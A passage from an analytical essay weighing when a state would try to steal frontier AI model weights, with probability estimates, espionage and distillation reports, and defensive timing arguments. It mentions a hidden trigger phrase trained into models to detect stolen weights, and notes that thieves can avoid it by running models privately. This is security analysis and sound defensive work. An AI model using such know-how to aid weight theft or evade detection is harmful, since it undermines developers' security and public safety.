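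For a theft attempted now, the starting values of 50 per cent for finding a route and 50 per cent for copying may therefore be too low, and the row with 90 per cent could be closer to the truth. For a theft in 2029, the starting values are guesses. Anthropic expects defence to get harder in some respects because it keeps adding computing sites run by providers whose security varies.

### One chance or several

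A state that is noticed stealing a model may not get a second chance, because the developer would respond with much tighter security. Dave Banerjee raises this possibility in *Why Steal Model Weights?* but doubts it, and would not be surprised if attackers had many chances, since security is hard.

Whether a state should try to steal the models that arrive during the wait depends on how the attempts are related. Suppose three models appear in three years. If the developer's limits on copying either work for all three or fail for all three, three attempts are no better than one, and the campaign has about an 11 per cent chance of success. If success on each attempt is independent once the state can get in at all, the chance of stealing at least one model is about 28 per cent. If the first attempt alerts the developer, trying early could prevent the state from stealing the model it most wants.

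A thief can reduce that risk by using the model in secret. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a hidden response to a secret phrase into its model, then type the phrase into any suspicious product to check whether it runs on stolen weights. This catches a thief who publishes the model or sells access to it, but not an intelligence service that runs it on its own computers. Banerjee thinks a state would have little reason to publish a stolen model.

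In the timing model, a state does better by stealing early unless the next AI model is worth far more than today's. If access has a 20 per cent chance of lasting another year and a theft halves that chance, waiting is better only if next year's model is worth more than 10 times as much as today's, even without discounting later gains. This assumes the state cannot regain access once it is lost. A state that can get back in loses less by stealing now, so next year's model would have to be worth even more to justify waiting, unless the theft would lead the developer to shut the state out for good.

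Such a jump is conceivable. Banerjee thinks an ordinary model has limited value to a thief, since open models are only months behind and weights reveal little about how the developer made them. An unreleased model that multiplied the pace of AI research would be worth more. If it made researchers five times as fast, a country that was behind could use it to overtake the leader.

Nevo holds that the value of stolen weights depends on what the attacker wants them for. In a contest between countries, an older model loses value as better ones appear, although stealing it might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. For someone who wants to do serious harm, the first model capable of that harm is enough, even if the developer has a better one a few months later, so such an attacker has no reason to wait for the strongest model.

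### What is public about states and AI developers

States are trying to get people and devices into AI companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times investigation that mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, a data-analysis company. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

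The companies seem to take insiders as seriously as hackers. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices into areas with different access rules. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its main AI laboratory in a building that other employees cannot enter.

None of these accounts describes a state with hidden access to a developer's computers, but that is weak evidence about whether any state has it. A company may have nothing to report because it has no intruder or because it has never looked closely. A company that found a state inside its network might also keep quiet, as the South Korean telecommunications company KT did in 2024.

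One incident gives some idea of how long improper access can go unnoticed, although it involved neither a state nor the weights. In April 2026, according to the rud.is commentary, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

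Some rivals have used distillation, which needs no intrusion because it trains a new model on an existing model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to three US agencies, six AI firms based in China did this on a large scale with American models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic counts seven such companies since February. Brundage thinks people sometimes exaggerate how much distillation achieves, because the copy tends to be weaker than the original.

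Distillation still weakens the case for waiting to steal a later model, because a state that can get part of a model's ability without breaking in has less reason to take risks for the rest. Developers are now making distillation harder, for example by showing users only summaries of a model's reasoning. Anthropic expects that closing routes like distillation will make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

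### Whether delaying a theft gains defenders much

At the starting values, dormancy, in which today's access is still there when the better model arrives, almost never happens. This matters for the argument that preventing a theft this year gains a developer little because a state can always wait and take the later model instead. In its simplest form, that argument relies on dormancy.

The argument is stronger if the state can keep coming back. A campaign that is inside 71 per cent of the time has the same chance of stealing the 2029 model whether or not anyone stopped it from taking the 2027 one. In that case, evicting the intruder gains about three months. If the developer changes nothing else, the state's chance in three years is still 11 per cent.

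But a developer can use those three years to improve its security. If it halves both the chance of finding a route to the weights and the chance of copying them, the campaign's chance of success drops to about 3 per cent. The SL5 Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, so a three-year delay could give a developer time to move from its present security to security designed for this attacker. A six-month delay would change much less, because the strongest measures take years to prepare.

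Until the theft happens, the state also cannot use any of the earlier models for its own research or weapons work. For someone who fears that a thief will misuse the first dangerous model, every month without a theft has value, even if the theft eventually happens.

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow the work on new models. A developer that expects the state to steal the model eventually may decide that the protection is not worth the delay, which would make the theft more likely to succeed.
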